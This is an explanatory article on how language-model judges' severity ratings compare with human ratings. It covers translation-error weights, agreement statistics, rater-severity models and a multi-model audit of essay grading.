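# Do language-model judges rate errors as more severe than people do, and can feedback on their reasoning correct it?

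## How a judge turns an error into a score

A language-model judge is a large language model used to grade a piece of work, such as a translation, a student's essay, a mathematical solution or another model's answer. It takes the work and grading instructions and returns a score, a label or a list of errors. It stands in for a human rater, who would follow much the same instructions. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on training models with written grading criteria, describes it as a scalable and cost-effective proxy for human evaluation.

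The main attraction of language-model judges is their low cost. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large study of how people grade translations, cite an estimate of about one US dollar per segment (a sentence or short passage) when three annotators mark it. At that rate, annotating their English–German test set, which had 1,418 segments in ten versions each, would cost about $14,000. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, put the price of their strongest judges at about a twentieth of that of expert annotation.

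A cheap grader is useful only if its grades mean the same as a person's, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. For instance, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) found in *LUCID* that GPT-5-mini accepted fewer steps of mathematical reasoning than human experts did.

Human raters vary too. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, list differences in skill, training, motivation and leniency. Popov and colleagues compared three groups of raters on the same English–Russian translations: professional linguists, native Russian speakers with strong English but no translation training, and the annotators of WMT, a yearly machine translation evaluation campaign. The WMT annotators marked far fewer errors than the linguists. A study could use any of these groups' ratings as its human reference, the ratings with which it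 compares its judge, and the choice affects how harsh the judge looks.

### One sentence, four steps

Translation researchers usually grade errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an unusually detailed written procedure. In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) turned it into a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt lists the error categories, defines the severity levels and shows three translations with the errors already marked.

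One of the three starts from an English news sentence that begins "Talks have resumed in Vienna to try to revive the nuclear pact" and ends by mentioning "stop-start negotiations". The Czech translation repeats "ve Vídni" ("in Vienna"), omits "stop-start", and calls the two sides "partaje", a poor word choice in this context.

Grading this sentence takes four steps. The first is detection, in which the grader decides whether there are errors and where they are, and here there are three. Next, the grader classifies the second "in Vienna" as an addition, the missing "stop-start" as an omission, and "partaje" as a terminology error. The grader then judges the severity of each error. The model annotation labels the addition and the omission major and the terminology error minor. The last step combines the labels into one score.

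*The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) points out that MQM doesn't ask raters for a quality score, but derives one from their labels with a formula. Every severity label therefore directly affects the total. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a newer protocol, raters mark errors and their severities, without categories, and then give a score from 0 to 100. A rater who has marked two major errors can still decide that the translation is fairly good overall.

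The severity step leaves a lot of room for opinion, so two raters can find and classify the same error, such as the doubled "in Vienna", and still disagree about how severe it is. Kocmi and Federmann's prompt describes a major error as one that disrupts the flow of a text whose meaning is still understandable, and the repetition fits that description. Freitag and colleagues gave their professional translators different definitions. An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, through a significant change in meaning or because it appears in a visible or important place. It is minor if readers would notice it without losing the meaning. The repetition wouldn't mislead anyone about where the talks took place, so a rater using these definitions could fairly call it minor.

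### What an error costs

In Freitag and colleagues' scoring scheme, a minor error adds 1 point and a major error adds 5. The Vienna sentence scores 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, where 0 is perfect. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking translation systems stably and telling them apart. The weight of 5 therefore doesn't measure how much more a major error harms a reader.

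There are a few exceptions. Minor punctuation errors carry a penalty of 0.1, but a punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma", carries the full 5. Neutral remarks, which record a rater's own preference, carry no penalty. A "non-translation", a segment too garbled to pick out individual errors, carries a penalty of 25, the same as five major errors. Raters could mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score. Almaghout and colleagues were still using the weights 5, 1 and 0.1 in October 2026.

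Other users of MQM weight errors differently. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) multiplies minor errors by 50, major errors by 150 and critical errors by 1,500, so a major error counts as much as three minor ones instead of five.

The critical level causes a subtler problem. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. Kocmi and Federmann's prompt includes it, and *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which builds on that prompt, gives 25 points as the general penalty for a critical error. Another of the prompt's three examples, a garbled Chinese business listing, has two critical errors and one minor error. The total is 51 points at those weights, but it would be 11 if the two critical errors were major. A judge that can label errors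 critical can therefore produce totals that a human rater under the 2021 scheme could never reach, even if the two agree on every error.

Penalties count upwards as a translation gets worse, while many published scores run the other way. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list of definitions, has a term for this, "score directionality": whether higher or lower is better. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, simply put a minus sign in front of the sum, so that errors with severities 2, 1 and 3 give a score of −6. *LQM* (2026) converts the penalties into a mark out of 100 that takes length into account:

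quality score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total penalty ÷ number of words))

The Czech sentence has 25 words. The three gradings below contain the same three errors and differ only in severity.

| Repeated "in Vienna" | Missing "stop-start" | "partaje" | Penalty | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minor | major | minor | 7 | 72 |
| major | major | minor | 11 | 56 |
| major | major | major | 15 | 40 |

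The severity offset is the average signed difference between a judge's ratings and the human reference on the same items. Its sign depends on the scale, because higher severity means a lower quality score. If the human reference is the middle row and the judge's grading is the bottom one, the difference (judge minus human) is +4 in penalty points and −16 in quality points, and both mean the judge is harsher. The total doesn't show how the judge reached it, since a judge could also get to 15 by keeping the middle row's labels and marking four more minor errors.

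### Three forms of output

The simplest output a judge can give is a rating of the whole work on an ordinal scale, often called a Likert scale, in which each number stands for a level of quality. Freitag and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 means that meaning and grammar are perfect, 4 that most of the meaning survives with a few grammar mistakes, 2 that significant parts are missing, and 0 that nearly everything is lost. Many judges return no list of errors, and a 4 alone doesn't show which errors the judge found or how severe they seemed.

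Whether an offset in such ratings matters depends on how they are used. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematics, distinguishes pairwise ranking, where the judge picks the better of two answers, from pointwise scoring, where it scores each answer separately. A judge that takes one point off every answer still ranks them correctly, but it can fail a student who deserved to pass.

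A finer output is a severity label on one error. Two levels, minor and major, are common, but RATE, the protocol Popov and colleagues used, has five. To compare its labels with MQM, they counted levels 2 and 3 as minor and levels 4 and 5 as major, and left out level 1, which covers negligible or arguable errors. Kim and colleagues had their judge use four levels, and counted 1 and 2 as minor and 3 and 4 as major. Such conversions can hide part of an offset. If a judge rates every error one level too high on the four-level scale, errors that should be 2s become 3s and change from minor to major, but errors that should be 1s become 2s and stay minor.

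The last form is a correct/incorrect label on one step of reasoning. Many models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before the answer, and a judge can check each step. *ProcessBench* (2024) and *Hard2Verify* (2025) are benchmarks for this kind of checking in mathematics. Murugaboopathy and colleagues worked mainly with PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels on solution steps. The original labels were "correct", "neutral" and "incorrect", and the researchers counted both neutral and incorrect steps as unsound.

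This format doesn't record severity. A number copied incorrectly gets the same label as a gap that invalidates the whole proof. Excessive strictness is visible only when a judge rejects steps that people accept, and the labels alone don't show whether the judge was too strict or saw an error where there was none.

### Whose reasoning the feedback is about

The phrase "feedback on reasoning traces" covers two quite different corrections.

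A judge might write in its own reasoning trace that a repeated phrase is clumsy but harmless, and then label the error major. A person or a program could give feedback by pointing to where the label doesn't match the reasoning. Training can also target the reasoning. Zhan and colleagues trained judges on synthetic traces that imitate how a human grader works through a translation, aiming to change how the judge reasons before it gives a score.

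The trace may instead be the work that the judge is grading, as when the judge labels the steps of another model's solution to a problem. Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's labels on such steps with those of human experts and added a plain-English description of the difference to the prompt. They told the judge that it predicted 83.1% of steps to be correct when the true rate was 91.3%, and that it under-rated computation steps by 14.8 percentage points and verification steps by 14.5. The judge then graded a new set of steps. This feedback covered the judge's verdicts but not how the judge reached them.

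One system can contain both kinds of trace, the solver's reasoning and the verifier's. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, describes a verifier that labels each step of a solution and can write a rationale for each label. A report that "trace feedback" made a judge less harsh is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which trace the feedback was about.

### Two meanings of calibration, and the question

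"Calibration" is also ambiguous. A judge's severity ratings are calibrated if they agree with human ratings in level and spread. Murugaboopathy and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, calling their judge calibrated when the share of steps it rates as sound matches the experts' share. In much of machine learning, calibration instead means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their stated probability and compares the probabilities in each group with how often the event happened.

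A judge's confidence can be perfectly calibrated even when it rates errors as more severe than people do. Suppose human raters label 30 of 100 errors major and 70 minor. The judge labels 50 major, with 60% confidence each time, and people agree on 30 of those. It labels the other 50 minor with complete confidence, and people agree on all of them. Its confidence matches how often people agree with it, but it labels 20 too many errors major. Better confidence figures could not remove those extra labels because the figures are already exact.

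Comparing the severity labels that judges and people give to the same errors shows whether judges are harsher, and by how much. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared scores from people and models on the same 64 items, which had errors in details such as colour, age and gender.

The second part is whether anyone can close the gap while keeping the judge and people in agreement on which errors exist. That condition matters because it is easy to make a judge lenient. In the PRM800K sample on which Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested their method, human labelers rated 91.6% of the steps as sound. A judge that accepted every step would agree with them 91.6% of the time and catch no errors.

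## Separating harsher ratings from extra errors found

The severity offset shows whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than people, because it averages the signed differences between the judge's ratings and the human ones. An agreement rate like that 91.6% doesn't show this.

*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) calls the same quantity "signed bias" and reports it next to the mean absolute error, which ignores the signs. A judge that marks half the exams two points too high and the other half two points too low has a mean absolute error of 2 and a bias of 0. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calls the offset "leniency" and defines it as the judge's total minus the correct total, so a positive number means a generous judge. Essay-scoring researchers often use a standardized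 mean difference, which expresses the offset relative to the spread of the scores. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) uses it to measure bias, alongside a measure of agreement.

### Why correlation misses an offset

Suppose people give five translations quality scores of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge gives them 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The judge is a point too harsh every time, so the offset (judge minus human) is −1 and none of the scores match, but the correlation is perfect. To calculate Pearson's correlation, we first subtract each rater's average, which is 3.6 for the people and 2.6 for the judge. That leaves 1.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6 for both, so the offset disappears. Rank correlations ignore it too, because they only use the order of the scores.

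*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of judge to a very strict teacher. In the study, judges marked nine models' answers to trivia questions. Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked the nine almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But its chance-corrected agreement with people on individual answers was only 66 out of a possible 100, while human raters scored 96 against their own majority vote. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one.

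Other common statistics give very different impressions of the five translations:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Severity offset (judge minus human) | −1 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 |
| Exact matches | 0% |
| Scores within one point | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 1 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.25 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.68 |

If the scale went up to 6, a judge that always rated one point too generously would get the same value in every row except the offset.

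### What kappa registers

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each score:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

In the example, the observed agreement is 0 and the expected agreement is 0.20, so kappa is −0.25, which is worse than chance. This version of kappa treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference.

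Quadratically weighted kappa, a standard statistic in essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of its size. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give a form of it that shows where the offset comes in:

weighted kappa = 2C ÷ (V₁ + V₂ + (n ÷ (n − 1)) × (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two raters' average scores, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of their scores, and C is the covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together. In the example, C, V₁ and V₂ are all 1.3 and the averages differ by 1, so weighted kappa is 2.6 ÷ (2.6 + 1.25), or about 0.68, compared with 1 if there were no offset.

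So an offset lowers weighted kappa, but squaring the differences removes their direction. We can't recover the offset's size from kappa either, because its effect depends on how much the scores vary. If people had given 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the judge was again one point lower every time, weighted kappa would be only 0.32. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns that the statistic can mislead when scores are highly skewed, and also reports the share of scores within one point of each other. That share wouldn't help here, since it is 100% for any judge that is always exactly one point off.

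Weighted kappa can also fall for reasons unrelated to harshness. A judge that scored the original five translations 4, 5, 4, 2 and 3 would have no offset but would put two pairs in the wrong order. Its weighted kappa would be 0.62, close to the harsh judge's 0.68. Adding a point to every score would fix the harsh judge completely but make the other judge worse.

Comparing weighted kappa with the Pearson correlation helps a little. Kappa is never higher than a positive correlation, and de Raadt and colleagues show that the two are equal when the raters have the same average and variance. A large gap therefore means that the average or variance of the judge's ratings differs from people's, but it doesn't show which.

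Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, make a similar point about yes/no labels. In their example of 100 items, the judge and the human both say yes to 40, only the human says yes to 10, only the judge says yes to 20, and neither says yes to 30. Kappa is 0.40. Swapping the 10 and the 20 leaves kappa, accuracy and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) unchanged, even though the judge now says yes too rarely instead of too often. But precision, the share of the judge's yeses that the human agrees with, rises from 67% to 80%, and recall, the share of the human's yeses that the judge finds, falls from 80% to 67%.

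### Splitting a 12-point gap

When a judge lists individual errors, we can measure harshness more directly by comparing the severity labels that the judge and people gave to the errors they both marked.

Suppose people mark 10 errors in a document, 8 minor and 2 major. At 1 point per minor error and 5 per major error, the penalty is 18. The judge marks the same 10 errors but labels 2 of the minor ones major, and it also marks 4 minor errors that people didn't.

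| | Minor | Major | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Judge, on the same 10 errors | 6 | 4 | 26 |
| Judge, on all 14 errors | 10 | 4 | 30 |

The judge's penalty is 12 points higher. Of these, 8 come from severity, because raising an error from minor to major adds 4 points, and 4 come from the extra detections. The general formula also has a term for errors that the judge misses:

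penalty gap = severity differences on matched errors + penalties for errors only the judge marked − penalties for errors only people marked

The judge found all 10 human-marked errors, so its recall is 100%. Its precision is 10 out of 14, or 71%. Relabelling the two raised errors as minor would cut the penalty from 30 to 22 but leave recall and precision unchanged. Deleting the four extra errors would raise precision to 100% but would not change how harshly the judge rated the rest.

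Error counts and total penalties aren't enough to separate harsher ratings from extra errors. Severity accounts for more of the 12-point gap than the four extra errors do, but counting those errors at the human average of 1.8 points each would attribute 7.2 points to them and only 4.8 to severity. The judge's own average of 2.14 points per error (30 ÷ 14) understates its harshness because the extra errors were all minor. It labels 40% of the matched errors major, but only 29% of all the errors it marks.

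An equal total can be just as misleading. If a judge missed four of the minor errors and rated another as major, its penalty would be 18, the same as the human one, but its recall would be only 60%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* deals with the same problem in checklist grading by reporting separately how often a judge accepts missing elements and how often it rejects elements that are there. These mistakes can cancel out in the leniency figure.

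The split depends on what counts as a match. Suppose that for one of the two raised errors, the judge highlights a whole phrase and the human highlights one word in it. A strict rule would count these as two different errors, a major one marked only by the judge and a minor one marked only by the human. Harsher severity ratings would then account for 4 points, the extra errors would add 9, and the missed error would subtract 1. The total would still be 12, but most of it would look like a detection problem. Span metrics for major errors in translation have a related problem, since a judge that raises a minor error to major seems to have found a major error that isn't there. In the worked example, the judge's precision on major errors alone would be 50%, even though people had marked all four of those errors.

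The four extra errors might be real ones that the human reference missed, which would make the judge look less precise than it is. Comparing severity only on matched errors, which both the judge and the human marked, avoids most of this problem. But matched errors may be the more obvious ones, so a severity offset measured on them won't necessarily hold for the rest.

### A model of rater severity

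So far the judge and the people have graded the same work. In large exams, different raters often grade different essays, and a low average could mean a strict rater or a weak set of essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, separates these explanations as long as the raters' work overlaps enough to link them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it as

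log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a particular rater gives a particular piece of work the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the higher of the two scores. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the ability of the person, or the quality of the work when there is no person to measure.
- δ, the difficulty of the item, such as an exam question or a grading criterion on which high scores are rare.
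- λ, the severity of the rater. A higher value makes the higher score less likely, whatever the work.
- τₖ, the threshold for score k. Going from 4 to 5 may take more than going from 2 to 3, whoever is grading.

For example, suppose θ − δ − τₖ is 0 for an essay on the border between a 3 and a 4. A rater with severity 0 is equally likely to give either score. For a rater with severity 1, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are −1, so when this rater gives one of the two scores, it is a 4 about 27% of the time.

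Severity estimates are meaningful only relative to a chosen zero point. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of twelve essay-grading judges, sets human severity to zero, so each judge's λ is its distance from people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) instead fits the model separately to human and language-model raters of summaries. Those fits have separate zero points, so subtracting a human severity from a judge's is meaningless unless the scales are first linked. The Rasch model is also less necessary when every rater grades everything. Sunkavalli's judges did, and simple averages put them in the same order of severity as the model.

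The sign of λ can be confusing when a high rating means something bad. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on a scale where higher answers meant more hateful. All nine had lower severity than the median human rater, which meant they were more ready to find a comment hateful, and most people would call that harsher. Likewise, if scores run from minor to critical, a judge that exaggerates errors will have a low Rasch severity.

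The basic model gives each rater a single severity, which is often too simple. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that even many extended versions assume that all raters are equally consistent, or that a rater is equally severe with everyone. Sachdeva and Boudol checked for variation between questions by adding a term for each pairing of a language model with one of the ten survey questions. Of the 90 terms, 30 were significantly different from zero, so a single severity for each model would have hidden differences between questions. The models were more likely to label a comment hate speech than their overall severity implied, but generally less likely to give high ratings on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide.

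Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a related model with a separate parameter for discrimination:

probability of a score of at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The thresholds βₖ set how good the work must be to earn each score, and α controls how sharply the probability rises around each threshold. A stricter judge has higher thresholds, and a judge that is worse at telling good work from bad has a lower α. In practice, the researchers compare judges with people using the estimated quality values, θ. If the judge's estimates span about as wide a range as the human ones but the whole distribution is shifted, they conclude that the judge is systematically stricter or more lenient. They measure the shift as a distance, which is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction.

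### Threshold and discrimination

The same distinction applies when a judge only accepts or rejects work. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, treats the judge as having some amount of evidence that a piece of work is flawed and rejecting it when the evidence passes a threshold. A hit is a flawed piece of work that the judge rejects, and a false alarm is a sound one that it rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

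d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the judge separates flawed work from sound work. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's threshold for rejecting work, and a negative value means the judge rejects readily.

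| Judge | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Rejects more readily | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better discrimination | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Worse discrimination | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Neither rate alone shows how strict a judge is or how well it detects errors. A judge can reach 93% hits by being better at the task or by rejecting more, and 31% false alarms can come from a strict threshold or poor discrimination.

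*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to test five language models that checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with a reasoning trace that described, in varying detail, how the assistant had supposedly checked them. This trace was part of the work being graded. As the traces became more detailed, the hit rate across the five models rose from 99.3% to 100%, and false alarms in the most affected model rose from 58% to 96%.

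The researchers interpret this as a shift in the threshold with no loss of detection. That seems right for the group, but a model with a 96% false-alarm rate rejects almost everything, so its hit rate would be nearly 100% even if it couldn't tell good recommendations from bad. Hit rates also had almost no room to rise, which makes d′ hard to estimate. There is better evidence that the models found the errors: in 98% of their correct rejections, they named the requirement the recommendation had broken.

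The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for flawed and sound work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes how to avoid this assumption by asking for confidence ratings. Each confidence level serves as a threshold, and plotting hits against false alarms at every threshold gives a curve. The area under that curve measures discrimination without assuming any particular shape for the distributions of evidence.

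Severity labels fit this framework if we treat "major" as the signal. In the worked example, the judge gave that label to both errors that people had rated major and to 2 of the 8 they had rated minor, a false-alarm rate of 25%. If those two were the most serious of the eight, the judge probably has a lower threshold for "major" than people do. If they were among the most trivial, it is probably bad at telling serious errors from trivial ones. We can't tell which from two-level human labels, but we could with a finer scale or labels from several people.

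### Why one human rater isn't enough

Human severity ratings are somewhat noisy, and this can make an unbiased judge look harsh. Suppose 100 errors are exactly on the border between minor and major, and every rater, human or model, is equally likely to choose either label. Rater A calls 50 minor. The judge calls about 25 of those major, so it seems to exaggerate half of the minor errors. But it also calls about 25 of Rater A's 50 major errors minor, so overall it is no harsher than Rater A.

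This is regression to the mean. When we select items because one rater scored them unusually low or high, we also select for that rater's mistakes, so other raters' scores will tend to be closer to the average. Random human error averages out over all items, so it doesn't bias the overall offset, but it does distort any comparison that first sorts items by human rating, such as how harsh the judge is on minor errors or on the best essays.

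A second human rater can show whether the judge differs from Rater A any more than another person would. If Rater B labels the same 100 errors independently, B will also call about 25 of A's minor errors major, which shows that the judge rates errors as another person would. In the worked example, the judge raised 2 of 8 minor errors, and there were only 2 major errors it could have lowered. If another human would also have raised 2 of the 8, the 8-point severity gap reflects the first human's labels more than it reflects the judge.

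Sunkavalli ran this kind of check on essay scores. The judges appeared to score weak essays too high and strong ones too low, a pattern that regression to the mean would also produce. Using four sets of English essays, each essay scored independently by two people, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. In the two sets where it remained, comparing the human raters with each other in the same way gave a slope in the opposite direction, so errors in the human scores don't explain the pattern.

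This check works only if the two raters' errors are independent. If Rater B can see Rater A's scores, or if both have learned to overlook the same kind of mistake, their shared errors will still look like a difference between the judge and people.

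## Scores for whole pieces of work

Sunkavalli ran that check as part of an August 2026 audit of essay grading. The audit measured the severity offset of 12 judges: six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. All 12 graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven also graded 1,400 English essays by school students; Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because it became unavailable partway through the audit. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

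Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses, tests and thresholds before collecting the data. This stops a researcher from picking whichever test gives the most striking result. Sunkavalli amended the plan once, before calculating any of the main results. However, the evidence for this timeline is Sunkavalli's own records, because the public copy of the plan went online only after the data collection.

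### The same essays, 219 points apart

ENEM graders give each essay five marks from 0 to 200, in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. The table below shows each judge's offset (the judge's score minus the human score, so a negative number means a harsher judge) and the correlation between the judge's totals and the human totals. The last column gives the average offset on four sets of English essays, as a percentage of the scale.

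| Judge | Offset, Portuguese (points) | Correlation, Portuguese | Offset, English (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −22 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17 |
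| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −18 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18 |

On the Portuguese essays, 11 of the 12 judges gave lower scores than people did. For ten of those 11, the difference met the minimum effect size that Sunkavalli had set in advance. The exception was Nova 2 Lite, whose offset was only −23. The twelfth judge, Llama 3.3, gave higher scores than people did, and its difference also met the minimum.

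The correlations are almost useless for spotting these differences in scoring level. Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 have similar correlations, 0.50 and 0.53, yet their scores for the same essays are 219 points apart on average. That is about 44 points on each of the five marks, more than a full step. Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation in the table, but its scores are 147 points too low.

The gap is large enough that, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would pass on their human score but fail on Nova Lite's. Asking the same judge again doesn't help much, because repeated scores were fairly similar and averaging them makes the result steadier but leaves the offset unchanged. Sunkavalli attributed 57% of the variation in the judges' scores to differences between essays on the same topic, 17% to differences in the judges' overall severity, and 14% to disagreements about particular essays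 beyond those differences in severity.

The main weakness of the Portuguese results is the human scores used as the reference. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the dataset has only one set of marks per essay and no information about the graders. If those graders were more generous than official examiners, the judges would look harsher than they are. Sunkavalli showed that measuring each judge against the average judge instead leaves the order and the 219-point spread unchanged, so the differences between judges are quite secure. But this comparison can't show whether judges are harsher than people, because that depends entirely on the human scores used as the baseline.

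### A better human reference

The English essays are better evidence on that question. They come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 essay-scoring competition, and two trained raters scored each essay independently. All 11 judges scored below the trained raters on all four sets. Their average offsets ranged from −12% to −31% of the scale, while the two human raters differed from each other by about 1%.

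Scores from eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than scores from two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' average scores varied 8 to 15 times as much as the difference between the two raters would imply. Sunkavalli also tried a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on set 1. For the median judge, 66% of all the essays passed with one of the trained raters but failed with the judge. By comparison, 4% passed with that rater but failed with the other trained rater.

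The size of the offset depended heavily on the essay set. On set 7, every judge scored essays too low by at least 24% of the scale. On set 8, which contains long narratives, Qwen3 32B scored them too low by only 1%, and its typical error against the human scores was slightly smaller than the typical difference between the two human raters. The best judge on that set also correlated more strongly with one rater (0.69) than the other rater did (0.62).

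There is little evidence that particular models are harsh or lenient in general. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge of the Portuguese essays but about average in English, and Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge there, gave scores that were 19% too low in English. The order of severity in English also changed when Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions. The new order had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the old one, compared with 0.89 in Portuguese. The spread between judges on set 1 changed less, from 33% of the scale to 26%.

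In another test, Sunkavalli asked the judges for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five separate marks. This changed their severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and the direction of the change varied by judge. A judge's offset therefore depends on its instructions and task.

All the judges ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, whose software could affect their scores. Sunkavalli capped each response at 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), too few for a judge to reason in writing before scoring. Judges that do so might have different offsets.

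### Weak essays and strong essays

An average offset can hide large differences between essays. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Researchers call this score compression because the judges' scores cover a narrower range than the human scores.

Regression to the mean probably exaggerates those two figures, since each Portuguese essay has only one human score. On the English essays, the check with a second rater still showed compression on sets 1 and 7, where all 11 judges became harsher as the essays improved. The median slope was −0.72 on set 1, whose scale spans 5 points, and −3.28 on set 7, whose scale spans 12. The compression disappeared on set 2 and reversed on set 8, where the median slope was +2.04 on a scale spanning 25 points.

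Where scores really are compressed toward the middle, adding a fixed number of points to every score would overrate weak essays even more and still leave the strongest ones too low.

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in six GPT and Llama models, which tended to score poor essays too high and good ones too low. They used ASAP sets 1 and 7, which Sunkavalli also used, and 1,917 essays by university students learning English. Because the researchers sorted the essays by a human score and then compared the models with that same score, regression to the mean could account for some of the pattern.

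They also read the essays on which models and people disagreed most. Many of the essays that people scored very low were readable but short and undeveloped, with little support for their claims. The models often scored these slightly higher and noted that the essay at least addressed the question. Essays that people gave full marks usually had some small mistakes, and an automatic grammar checker flagged at least one error in every one of them, most often in spelling. The models gave these essays lower scores and mentioned the mistakes in their feedback.

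The models seem to mark down long, well-developed essays for small mistakes and overrate short ones that answer the question. This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. A second grader can only match or lower a full-mark score, so every disagreement at the top of the scale looks like harshness. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets can't test whether people are more tolerant of small errors in well-argued essays.

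Whether models scored above or below people also varied. On set 7, most models scored below people. On the learners' essays, Llama 2 scored above people at most quality levels, while the other five scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Newer models weren't consistently closer to people. GPT-5 mini had the smallest average error of the three GPT models on the two ASAP sets, but it did worse than GPT-4.1 on the learners' essays.

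The models' scores were consistent with their comments, which contained more criticism of low-scoring essays and more praise of high-scoring ones. Random scoring is therefore unlikely to explain why the models disagreed with people.

### When the judge is updated

A judge's severity can also change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. A positive number means the newer model gave higher scores.

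| Change | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line, so they show no general trend towards harsher or more lenient scoring. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its average fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if its students wrote as well as before. A correction based on human-scored essays, which removed most of the average offset in Sunkavalli's tests, would have to be measured again for each version.

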